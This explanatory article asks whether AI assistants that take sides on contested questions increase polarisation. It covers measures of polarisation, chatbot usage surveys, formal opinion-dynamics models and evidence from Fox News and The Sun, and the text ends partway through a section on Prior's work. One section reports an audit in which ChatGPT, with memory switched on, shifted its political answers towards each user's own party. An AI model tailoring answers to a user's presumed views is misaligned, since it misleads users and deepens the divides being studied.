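# Do AI assistants that take a side on contested public questions increase polarisation?

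## What polarisation is and what it means for an assistant to take a side

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them mostly for work, study and everyday queries, but some also ask about politics, such as what a tariff does, where a candidate stands or whether the country takes in too many immigrants. On questions like the last, citizens disagree about values as well as facts, and an answer can favour one side. It is hard to establish whether such answers drive the public further apart, partly because "polarisation" refers to several things that can change independently. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale*, a paper on measuring hostile feelings between political camps, found that two-thirds of studies do not define what they are studying.

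### What surveys measure

Attitude polarisation is the distance between the policy positions of opposing groups, or the spread of positions in a population. Many papers call it ideological or issue polarisation. The simplest measure uses one policy question. Suppose a survey asks Americans to place themselves on a scale from 1 (admit far fewer immigrants) to 7 (admit far more). If Democrats average 5 and Republicans average 3, the party means are 2 points apart.

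The distance between the parties' average views can grow without any change in the spread of opinion across the country. If Democrats who want less immigration switched to the Republican Party, the averages would move further apart although nobody had changed their mind about immigration. Some researchers also consider the shape of the distribution of opinion. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, a review of the research, describes issue polarisation as bimodal, meaning that people cluster around two distinct positions.

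A shift of the whole public in one direction is different from polarisation. The invented numbers below show what could happen when two parties of equal size hear a source argue for more immigration.

| What happens | Democrats' mean | Republicans' mean | Public's mean | Distance between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Both parties move towards the source | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
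| Only Democrats move | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| Only Republicans move | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 1.5 |
| Democrats move towards it, Republicans away | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

When both parties move, the source has persuaded both without polarising them. When only one party moves, the public's mean rises by a quarter of a point whichever party it is, but the distance between the parties grows in one case and shrinks in the other. The bottom row shows backlash, in which opinion moves away from the position a source argues for. The average there stays the same, but the parties end up a full point further apart. A study that reports only its participants' average movement therefore cannot show whether the parties moved closer together or further apart.

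Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (most cold and negative) to 100 (most warm and positive), with 50 as neutral. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. Researchers also ask people to rate the other side on honesty and similar traits, or to say how much social distance they would keep from its members. The gap is easy to calculate in the United States, which has a two-party system, but in a multiparty system researchers have to decide which parties count as the other side. *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* describes an index that covers all the relevant parties and takes account of their vote shares.

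Results can depend on whom people are asked to rate. The survey in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* asked people to rate six named politicians on the thermometer, three from each party, so it measured feelings about leaders, which may differ from feelings about their voters. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, an experiment with news from the opposing camp, participants grew colder towards people who disagreed with them about immigration but did not become more negative towards the other party.

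Perceived polarisation is the distance that people believe separates the two sides. A survey can measure it by asking respondents where the typical Democrat and the typical Republican stand on the same immigration scale. If a respondent answers 6 and 2 but the true means are 5 and 3, the perceived distance is 4 points and the actual distance is 2. People tend to overestimate the distance. *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* uses "false polarisation" to mean overestimating both how much people disagree and how consistent each side's views are. *Seeing Red* notes, in reviewing earlier work, that strong partisans see larger differences than weak ones.

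The error has consequences. According to research summarised in *Red and blue states*, people who expect the population to be polarised are more likely to attend rallies and donate to candidates, whatever the population really thinks. An assistant could affect perceived polarisation without persuading anybody about policy, by describing well or badly what each party's voters want.

### Ways of taking a side

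Suppose that many people ask an assistant whether their country should admit fewer immigrants.

An assistant has a lean if its ordinary answers consistently favour one side of a contested question. It gives everyone who asks much the same reply, which might contain three paragraphs on what immigration adds to the economy and one closing sentence on pressure on housing. An assistant can have a lean without recommending anything, and without anyone having told it to favour a side. One lopsided reply is not enough to establish a lean, so audits of deployed assistants ask them many questions.

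Instructed advocacy is more forceful. An experimenter or an operator (the business or campaign that runs the chatbot) gives the chatbot a position to argue for. It might be told to convince the user that the country should admit fewer immigrants, and it then argues for that throughout the conversation and answers each objection. This method suits experiments because researchers can randomly assign which side each user hears and compare the results. But an instructed advocate is told to change the user's mind, while a leaning assistant may only be answering a question with a slight tilt, so a large effect from the advocate does not show that a slight tilt also has a large effect.

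Accommodation means the assistant shifts its answer towards what it infers the user already believes. For example, it puts the benefits of immigration first for a user who once mentioned volunteering for a refugee charity, and the costs first for one who has complained about the border. Researchers at Princeton University tested for this shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They had 160 people put the same political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory of past conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party.

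An assistant can lean towards one side overall while also accommodating each user's politics. For example, its answers on immigration might be scored from −3 (strongly for less) to +3 (strongly for more), with Democrats receiving answers that average +1.5 and Republicans +0.5. The lean is +1, the average over both groups, and the accommodation is half a point in each direction. An auditor who asks every question from a blank account would find the lean but miss the accommodation. This matters for polarisation because the two parties receive the same message only if the assistant leans without accommodating.

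### How many people ask assistants about politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact share who use chatbots as 49%, up from 33% in 2024, but Pew changed its question in between, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

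ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot in the United States. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 44% of adults report using it, compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for xAI's Grok and 6% for Anthropic's Claude. Among adults under 30, 61% use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over. Since 49% of adults use any chatbot, about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT. It therefore comes closer than any other assistant to being a shared source, one that people on both sides consult.

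The share of adults who use chatbots for politics is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 8% to about 44%. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms, according to a Pew survey conducted in October 2026, weeks before the vote. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives 21% from a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in March that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who do. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a similar figure, 40%, from the civic group NCoC and the Carter Center.

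Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked about current use and a single set of elections. AP-NORC combined people who had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue with people who only planned to. Verasight asked about politics in general. Its question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and offered a list of reasons, with "never" as one of the options. That wording implies that respondents already use chatbots this way, which probably inflates the total.

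Estimates of how many people get news from AI depend on how often they must use it to be counted. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 61% of adults never get news from chatbots, 20% rarely do, 15% sometimes do and 4% often do. The share who get news from chatbots is therefore 39% if rare use counts, 19% if only "sometimes" and "often" count, and 4% if only "often" counts. Gallup's May 2026 polling, reported in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), also shows different levels of use, with 7% relying on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and information and 57% not using it for news at all.

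Some people also come across politics while asking about something else. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,954 adults from October 2025. About two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, and the parties barely differed (22% of Republicans, 19% of Democrats). Asked what they had used chatbots for, only a third of those people chose finding information about politics. They make up about 7% of all adults, close to Pew's 8% a year later. It is hard to separate looking for politics from coming across it, since 44% of the same group said they had been checking current events, which often means politics.

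Probably fewer than a tenth of American adults deliberately consult a chatbot about politics. Many more come across political content in AI answers, though how many more is unclear. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and a survey question about chatbots may miss this entirely.

Most people who deliberately use AI chatbots for election information want facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, while 40%, or about 3% of all U.S. adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that records of actual queries also contain many more factual questions than requests for a judgement.

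### The rival claims and how to read the evidence

One claim is that an assistant that takes a side leaves opposing groups further apart, or more hostile, than they would otherwise have been. A second is that it leaves them closer than they would have been, and a third is that it makes little difference either way.

Each of these claims can be true of a different measure. The parties' average positions on immigration might converge while the thermometer gap grows, if Republicans accepted some of the assistant's arguments but resented Democrats for having it on their side. All of the claims also depend on what people would otherwise read. Someone who doesn't ask an assistant about immigration may read nothing about it, or may turn to a partisan website with a much stronger slant.

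Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers normally vary. If the standard deviation on the seven-point immigration scale is 2 points, an effect of 0.1 SD moves the average answer by 0.2 points. In the Princeton audit, the shift towards the user's own party was also 0.10 SD, but that was a little under 0.1 points on a seven-point scale of slant, because the ratings varied less.

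An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. If researchers ask 1,000 people to use a chatbot, only half of them do, and those 500 move by 0.2 SD while the rest don't move, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.1 SD. This is the right measure of what happens when a company offers an assistant to the public, but it understates the effect on the people who use it.

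## When a one-sided source widens a gap: formal models of opinion change

Formal models of opinion change represent each opinion as a number and specify how that number changes when a person hears another view. They show which facts would determine whether an assistant that takes a side moves opposing groups further apart or closer together, but they can't establish how AI assistants affect the public.

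### Two groups and an assistant

Suppose that opinion on an issue runs from −1 (the left-wing extreme) to +1 (the right-wing extreme). A group whose average opinion is x uses an assistant whose answers sit at a. The group moves to

x + w(a − x)

where w is the weight it gives the assistant. A group with w = 0 ignores the assistant, a group with w = 1 adopts its position outright, and a group with w = 0.1 moves a tenth of the way towards it.

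With a right-wing group R and a left-wing group L, the gap between them is x_R − x_L. Subtracting the old gap from the new one gives

change in the gap = w_R(a_R − x_R) − w_L(a_L − x_L)

Each term is one group's movement, with movement to the right counted as positive. The gap grows if the right-wing group's term is larger than the left-wing group's.

In the table below, the groups start at −0.4 and +0.4, and any group that trusts an assistant gives it a weight of 0.1.

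| Situation | Left | Right | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Both trust an assistant at −0.2 | −0.38 | +0.34 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Only the left trusts an assistant at −0.2 | −0.38 | +0.40 | +0.01 | 0.78 |
| Only the left trusts an assistant at −0.8 | −0.44 | +0.40 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| The left trusts an assistant at −0.2, and the right moves away by 5% of its distance | −0.38 | +0.43 | +0.025 | 0.81 |
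| Each side trusts its own assistant, at −0.6 and +0.6 | −0.42 | +0.42 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Each side trusts its own assistant, at −0.2 and +0.2 | −0.38 | +0.38 | 0 | 0.76 |

When both groups trust the left-leaning assistant, the public's average opinion moves left and the gap narrows. When only the left trusts it, the gap still narrows, but the average opinion moves slightly right, because the assistant is less left-wing than the people listening to it.

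If both groups give a shared assistant the same weight, its position cancels out of the formula, and the gap changes by −w(x_R − x_L). An assistant at −0.8 would therefore also reduce the gap to 0.72, but it would move the public's mean position by 0.08 instead of 0.02.

Unequal weights change this only if the assistant is more extreme than one of the groups. An assistant at −0.2 lies between them, so anyone who moves towards it narrows the gap. An assistant at −0.8 is 0.4 away from the left and 1.2 away from the right, so it widens the gap if the left gives it more than three times the weight that the right does. Without backlash, the gap grows only when a more extreme assistant pulls one group outwards and the other group's movement doesn't offset this. If each side hears only from its own assistant, rival assistants at ±0.6 widen the gap because both pull outwards, while rivals at ±0.2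 narrow it.

Backlash amounts to a negative weight on the source's position. In the table, the left's movement narrows the gap by 0.02, while the right's retreat widens it by 0.03. A retreat of just over 3% of the right's distance from the source would cancel out the left's movement.

The formula also covers accommodation. If the shared assistant at −0.2 shifts its answers by 0.1 towards each group, the left hears −0.3, the right hears −0.1, and the gap falls to 0.74 instead of 0.72. The gap would widen only if the shift exceeded 0.4 in each direction, half the original distance between the groups.

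### Adding other people

People consult an assistant more than once, and they also talk to each other. Repeating the shared-assistant case ten times, with the same weight each time, would shrink the gap from 0.8 to 0.28. If the repetition continued indefinitely, everyone would end up at −0.2.

The DeGroot model, one of the oldest in the field, gives the same result. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarises it as a model in which people average their neighbours' opinions until they reach consensus. If a source that never changes its position reaches everyone, and everyone else's opinion can change, the consensus must form at the source's position, however little weight people give it. This is implausible for real politics, where people keep some of their earlier views.

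The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives each person's initial opinion a permanent weight. Suppose people give a weight of 0.5 to their initial opinion, 0.4 to friends on their own side and 0.1 to an assistant at −0.2. Opinions settle at about −0.37 and +0.30, a gap of 0.67. If they had no friends and gave the remaining 0.9 to their initial opinion, the gap would be 0.72, as in the table. Friends strengthen the assistant's effect because they listen to it too. They also do this when the assistant widens the gap. If only the left trusts an assistant at −0.8, the gap reaches 0.87 with friends and 0.84 without.

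This influence depends on the source not changing its opinion. In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) compared media sources that never update their opinions with sources that adjust them as ordinary people do. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 people with nine friends each, opinions average 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each person gives a source at 0.6 a tenth as much weight as their friends and initial opinion combined. By the paper's formulas, a fixed source would raise the average to 0.5, and an adjusting source would raise it to at most 0.40006. An assistant is closer to the fixed source because one user's objections don't change what the next user hears, though it would be less fixed if it learned from its users.

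Their theorems are about the average, but the same equations also give the gap between groups. If everyone has the same number of equally strong ties, that gap does not depend on the position of a source that reaches everyone, as in the two-group case.

An assistant can also enter the network by editing what people write to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. The models tilted the posts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism, even when told to preserve the original meaning. In the researchers' version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, such a tilt works like an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes. In simulations on real network data, small tilts in individual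 posts produced a much larger shift in average opinion. If everyone in the model is equally attached to their initial opinion, the tilt moves them all by the same amount, which persuades them without widening the gaps between them.

Fixed sources that disagree with each other prevent consensus in the model from *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010). The model includes "stubborn agents", such as parties and media outlets, which influence others but never change their own opinions. When an ordinary person meets someone, they move part of the way towards that person's opinion, by the same formula as above. With stubborn agents on different sides, ordinary people's opinions keep fluctuating. In one example, two ordinary people stand in a chain between stubborn agents at 0 and 1. Over time, the opinion of the person next to 0 averages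 one third and the other person's averages two thirds. If every stubborn agent held the same position, expected opinion would settle there.

### Ignoring or rejecting distant views

In the models so far, a source influences people however far its position is from theirs. In bounded-confidence models, people listen only to views within a certain distance of their own, called the confidence bound. With a bound of 0.5, the left-wing group in the worked example would listen to an assistant at −0.2 but the right-wing group would not, so the gap would be 0.78. An assistant at −0.8 would also reach only the left-wing group, and the gap would be 0.84. An assistant at −1 would reach neither group, so the gap would not change. An assistant therefore widens the gap when it is more extreme than the group on its side but still within that group's confidence bound.

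According to *Opinion dynamics* (2016), a review of the field, the whole population converges on a source if the bound is wide enough for the source to reach everyone. Narrower bounds split the population. Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, placed a source at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When people interacted only with the source, the share who followed it equalled the bound, so a bound of 0.3 won over the 30% who started within reach. When people also talked to each other, a very strong source sometimes won fewer followers than a weaker one. Its nearest followers joined it so quickly that they moved out of range of people in the middle, whom they might otherwise have drawn towards the source.

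*Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) simulated an AI system in a bounded-confidence model of 500 people. When everyone took account of the AI's answer, however far it was from their own opinion, all opinions converged, even if the answer had a weight of only 0.01. When people used the answer only if it was within a set distance of their own opinion, separate clusters usually survived. The AI reported the average opinion of the community, so it had no lean of its own. If everyone took account of an AI that did lean to one side, opinions would presumably still converge, but at a different point.

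Rival sources don't guarantee a split either. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, modelled people who choose between two opposed media sources and are more likely to consult the one closer to their own view. Someone at +0.4 would choose the right-hand source about 88% of the time. With the sources at ±0.5, the population split into two camps if the confidence bound was below about 0.5. Above that, people kept influencing each other across the divide and formed a single cluster, which could then drift towards one of the sources.

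In repulsion models, people also move away from views they find too distant. Pradhan and Ujjwal (2025), in *Diversity mitigates polarization and consensus in opinion dynamics*, simulated 500 people with no outside source. As the researchers widened the range of views people found acceptable, the outcome changed from scattered opinions to two opposed camps and then abruptly to consensus. Alidou, Baligács and Hazła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, proved a related result for people who hold opinions on many topics. If two people move closer when their overall views correlate positively and further apart when they correlate negatively, the population ends up in two groups with exactly opposite views.

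In a repulsion model, a fixed source that reaches everyone attracts people near it and drives away those far from it, as in the table row where the gap rises to 0.81. But a source that both groups find acceptable can keep them from moving apart even if they repel each other. Araújo (2026), in *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics*, analysed two hostile blocs that read a shared summary of the public discussion. In his main example, the blocs moved apart when the summary had less than about 29% of the total influence on people and moved together when it had more. A biased summary shifted the mean opinion but didn't change the disagreement between the blocs. Araújo's summary is computed from the population's own opinions, but the same algebra holds for a fixed source as long as it attracts both blocs. He describes repulsion as "a modeling hypothesis, not an empirical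 universal".

### Rational disagreement about reliability

In all of these models, the weight w is an assumption. Models of rational learning explain how w might arise and why two groups might give the same assistant different weights.

Suppose two people disagree about whether immigration lowers local wages. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, and the second thinks there is a 90% chance. Both think an assistant is equally likely to be reliable (right nine times in ten) or useless (right half the time). The assistant answers that immigration does not lower wages. By Bayes' rule, the first person's estimate rises from 10% to 21% and the second's from 90% to 95%, so their beliefs move slightly closer. But the probability the first person gives to the assistant being reliable falls from 50% to 26%, while the second person's rises to 62%.

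They then ask the assistant a yes-or-no question on which both are undecided, at 50%, and it answers yes. The first person moves to 61% and the second to 75%. They now differ by 14 percentage points, even though both reasoned correctly from the same answer. Someone convinced that the assistant is wrong more often than right would rationally move away from its answer, so backlash doesn't require anger or stubbornness.

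A standard result holds that two people who see the same informative signals will eventually agree if they know how the signals relate to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about that relationship can leave them in substantial, permanent disagreement. In one of their examples, a country is suspected of running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites looks like proof, but residue everywhere suggests faulty instruments. People who differ over how soon to doubt the instruments can draw different conclusions from the same readings. The outcome depends on how much probability people give to surprising levels of reliability. If that probability falls off very fast, as in a normal distribution, they still eventually agree.

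Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, modelled how people come to trust a source by checking its reports against their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. In the simplest version, a person's trust in a source settles at

α + bβ/a

where α is the source's true accuracy and β its political bias, while a and b are the accuracy and bias of the person's own reasoning (a no longer stands for the assistant's position here). All four are correlations. Take a right-leaning source with accuracy 0.5 and bias 0.4. A right-leaning person with weak judgement (a = 0.2) and a small bias (b = 0.1) will trust it at 0.7. A left-leaning person with the opposite bias will trust it at 0.3. Both would trust an unbiased source with accuracy 0.6 at exactly 0.6, so the right-leaning person prefers the less accurate source. The weaker people's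 own judgement is, the more a small bias distorts their trust, because they have so little else to check the source against.

When everyone in this model shares one unbiased source, disagreement is generally small even if they are biased. Once biased sources are available, small biases can produce large disagreements, and showing people a wider range of sources does not necessarily reduce them. A shared assistant that favours one side falls between these cases, because everyone still uses the same source but the favoured side trusts it more.

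### What only data can supply

The models do not specify how much weight each group gives an assistant, where the assistant's position lies relative to the groups, or how often backlash occurs.

The weight must be an average over the whole group, including people who never use the assistant. If 8% of each group consulted a shared assistant, in line with Pew's estimate for the midterms, and each user moved a tenth of the way towards it, the group's weight would be 0.008 and the gap would fall from 0.8 to about 0.794. This calculation leaves out any influence users have on their friends. Experiments can measure how far users move, provided they report w_L and w_R separately.

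To find the assistant's position, researchers have to place its answers on the same scale as the public's opinions. An assistant that an audit places left of centre could be to the left of the average Democrat or between the two parties. The difference matters because, without backlash, only an assistant outside the two parties' positions can widen the gap. Where the assistant sits relative to the parties may vary from issue to issue. If it accommodates its users, it also takes a different position with each party's supporters.

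The gap depends on each group's average movement, so backlash from a few people may not widen it. Suppose again that the left moves a tenth of the way towards an assistant at −0.2, while some right-wing users retreat from it by 5% of their distance. If the other right-wing users don't respond, more than two-thirds of the right must retreat before the gap grows. If the others move a tenth of the way towards the assistant, as the left does, almost nine in ten must retreat.

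## Evidence from slanted television and newspapers

Regular Fox News viewers are far more likely than other Americans to be Republicans, but that doesn't show that the channel changed their minds. People tend to choose outlets that agree with them (selective exposure), and outlets adapt to their audiences' views. To measure how much a slanted source influences people, researchers need cases where something unrelated to politics changes who sees it. Television and newspapers have provided several such cases, which economists call natural experiments.

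### Accidents that changed what people saw

Fox News, a conservative 24-hour news channel, launched in October 1996. Local cable companies had limited channel space and reached deals with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often differed in whether they could watch it. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) studied 9,256 towns, about 20% of which had the channel by 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it.

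Whether a town later got Fox did not predict how its vote changed between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996, before voters could have watched the channel. This makes it less likely that the comparison is misleading because Fox went first to towns that were already moving right. Which towns got Fox also depended partly on when their cable company signed with it. AT&T's cable affiliates, which included a company that signed early, carried Fox in 32.5% of their towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%.

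An effect of half a point on a town implies a larger effect on the people who watched. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if viewers are defined as everyone who watched in the past week, and 11% to 28% if they are defined as people who watched for at least one half-hour block. The town-level estimate was probably too high, however. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the towns in the comparison group actually had Fox by 2000. With better data, the town-level estimate falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

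These numbers measure a shift in votes, which is only weak evidence about the distance between the parties. The effect was smaller in Republican congressional districts, possibly because fewer people there were left to convince, so Fox may have made voting slightly more similar across places. Part of the shift also came from higher turnout among conservatives in Democratic-leaning districts, which doesn't require anyone to change their opinion.

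By 2008 nearly every cable subscriber could watch Fox, so Martin and Yurukoglu looked instead at its channel number. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and the position depended largely on when the local cable system added the channel. A typical difference in position (one standard deviation) led to 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week. Those minutes raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among voters whose viewing depended on the position. The same test for MSNBC, which turned towards liberal programming around 2006, gave an effect near zero, but with wide uncertainty.

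Satellite subscribers provide a check on this design because they see the same channel numbers everywhere in the country. If cable companies had given Fox a better channel position where people already liked it, satellite subscribers in those areas would have watched more Fox too, but they did not.

*The Sun*, Britain's best-selling newspaper, had strongly supported the Conservatives but endorsed Labour at the start of the 1997 election campaign. Three smaller papers that had not endorsed Labour in 1992 also did so. *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift* (Ladd and Lenz, 2009) used a survey that had interviewed the same people repeatedly since 1992. Among 211 voters who read one of the four papers before the switch, Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9% in 1992 to 58.3% in 1997. Among 1,382 other voters, it rose from 32.2% to 43.0%. The rise among readers was 8.6 percentage points larger.

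The survey recorded what people read before the papers switched, so readers could not have chosen them for the papers' new politics. Ladd and Lenz also compared readers with non-readers who had similar voting histories and opinions of the parties, and their estimates for all readers ranged from 8.6 to 14.0 points. The sample is small, so the 8.6-point figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. This is again a shift in votes, and it came from people who had not voted Labour in 1992, so it was persuasion across party lines. However, the study did not compare the policy views of the two parties' supporters.

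The longest-running case is the boycott of *The Sun* in Merseyside, the county around Liverpool. It began after a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in April 1989 led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters and *The Sun* falsely blamed the supporters. The boycott continues today. For *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, Foos and Bischof (2022) had coders read a sample of *The Sun*'s editorials about the European Union. The coders classed 80% of them as Eurosceptic, compared with 6% at its rival, the *Daily Mirror*. The boycott therefore removed a Eurosceptic newspaper from one region for a reason unrelated to Europe.

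In surveys, the share of Merseyside residents who read *The Sun* fell from 18% to 7%, with no change in the rest of northern England. Support for leaving the EU fell by about 11 percentage points relative to the rest of the North. The two areas had followed parallel trends before 1989, which makes it more plausible that these would have continued without the boycott. Merseyside began to receive extra EU funding only in 1994, after most of the fall in support for leaving had happened. In the 2016 referendum, Merseyside's Leave vote was 8 to 9 points lower than predicted from its 1975 vote and the trend elsewhere in the North.

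The effect seems a little too large. If readership and support for leaving the EU both fell by 11 points, every lost reader would have to be someone the paper would have turned against the EU. The true effect could be smaller, since the margin of error runs from about 5 to 18 points. Readers may also have influenced people around them, and some former readers switched to the pro-EU *Mirror*, though Foos and Bischof think the *Mirror* explains little of the change because it published few editorials about Europe.

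They measured a shift in opinion, but one of their results also bears on gaps between groups. The change was largest among unskilled and semi-skilled workers, who had been the most likely to read *The Sun*. A newspaper that mainly reaches one social class moves that class's opinions relative to those of other classes. If *The Sun*'s readers were already more Eurosceptic than professionals, the newspaper would have widened the gap between them, even though it drove nobody away from its position.

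### The same channel can narrow or widen the gap

Martin and Yurukoglu came closest to measuring the gap. They fitted a model in which people prefer channels close to their own politics, and their politics then shift towards those of the channels they watch. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how watching each channel for three more minutes a week would change the chance of voting Republican in the 2008 election.

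| Viewer | Fox News | CNN | MSNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Democrat | +1.03 | +0.01 | −0.11 |
| Centrist | +1.00 | −0.41 | −0.57 |
| Median Republican | +0.45 | −0.60 | −0.72 |

A minute of Fox moves the median Democrat more than twice as far as the median Republican, because the Democrat starts further from Fox's position. CNN and MSNBC move the Republican more. If everyone watched the same one of these channels for the same amount of time, the median Democrat and the median Republican would vote more alike.

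People don't watch the same amount, though. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years, and their index of polarisation rose by about 2.5% as new clusters of opinion formed on the left and right. When they removed viewers' preference for like-minded news, the index rose less than half as much, and opinion stayed in roughly one cluster with fewer people at the extremes. The whole distribution of opinion also moved right, because Fox was further from the centre than its competitors and now had left-wing viewers to persuade.

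Even with the preference for like-minded news, the increase is small. It is similar to the rise in attitude polarisation that Martin and Yurukoglu found in a decade of survey data, but that estimate is uncertain and the true rise could be zero. On the same index, polarisation in the House of Representatives grew more than ten times as fast. The model also leaves out affective polarisation, where the evidence of an increase in recent decades is stronger.

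### Paying people to change their news

Experiments can directly change which news people get. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarises one such experiment, published in 2025 by the political scientists Broockman and Kalla. In September 2020, they recruited about 800 regular Fox viewers who rarely watched CNN. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, 92% of them were Republicans, and they watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. The researchers randomly chose more than 300 of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, with regular quizzes to check that they did.

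PolitiFact reports that after four weeks, the people paid to watch CNN believed less misinformation about Joe Biden, knew more about Donald Trump's positions and had changed some of their views on issues. They were also more aware that channels choose which topics to cover. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the effect to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel reports the facts that help its side and leaves out those that don't.

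The experiment measured opinion change only among Republicans. They became more moderate, so the gap between them and Democrats would have narrowed if Democrats' views stayed the same. But the researchers had to pay them $15 an hour to watch. Broockman told Poynter (2022) that partisan media has power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

A gentler intervention had much less effect on opinion. For *The consequences of online partisan media*, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,037 internet users during the 2018 midterm campaign. They asked a third of them to make Fox News their browser homepage for a month and another third to use HuffPost, a left-leaning site. They also encouraged people to change whom they followed on social media. People's news reading changed for at least eight weeks, according to records of about 19 million web visits.

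Despite this, the researchers found little direct effect on political beliefs. The University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions* (2021) reports that the main effect was a loss of trust in the mainstream press, which could follow exposure to either a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet. A study that measured only policy views would have missed it. The loss of trust could still affect polarisation later, since people who distrust shared sources may rely more on partisan ones, but the experiment does not show that they do.

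Whether people read a newspaper can matter more than its slant. In 2005 researchers randomly gave people in Virginia subscriptions to the liberal *Washington Post* or the conservative *Washington Times*. According to Martin and Yurukoglu, reading either paper raised the Democratic vote. Foos and Bischof note that the same experiment found no effect on opinions about the Iraq War, and suggest that people's views on such a prominent issue had already hardened.

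None of these experiments lets people avoid politics altogether, as they can at home. Arceneaux and Johnson's *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013) reports experiments that let some participants choose between partisan programmes and entertainment, while others had to watch what they were assigned. The partisan programmes had weaker effects when people could choose, because the people they would have influenced most tended to watch entertainment instead. Foos and Bischof infer from this work that people who come across political news while looking for entertainment are easier to persuade than people who seek out politics. Many readers of *The Sun* came across its political news this way, because they bought it for sport and celebrity news.

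A later type of experiment separates the effect of choosing a story from the effect of reading it. Participants say which outlet they would prefer, and researchers then randomly let some of them choose and assign stories to the rest. This shows how a partisan story affects both the people who would have chosen it and those who would have avoided it. Unlike the natural experiments, this design can directly measure whether the gap between audiences widens. Researchers have found that partisan stories can make their usual readers more extreme, but can also persuade people who would not have picked them. Stories from the opposing side can bring the audiences closer together.

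### From three networks to hundreds of channels

In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior gave the best-known account of how choice itself might polarise politics. In the 1960s and 1970s, most American households received only a few channels, and the three national networks broadcast the news at about the same time. People who turned on the television for entertainment often ended up watching the news. Many of them had little interest in politics and weak party loyalties, but they learned enough to vote.

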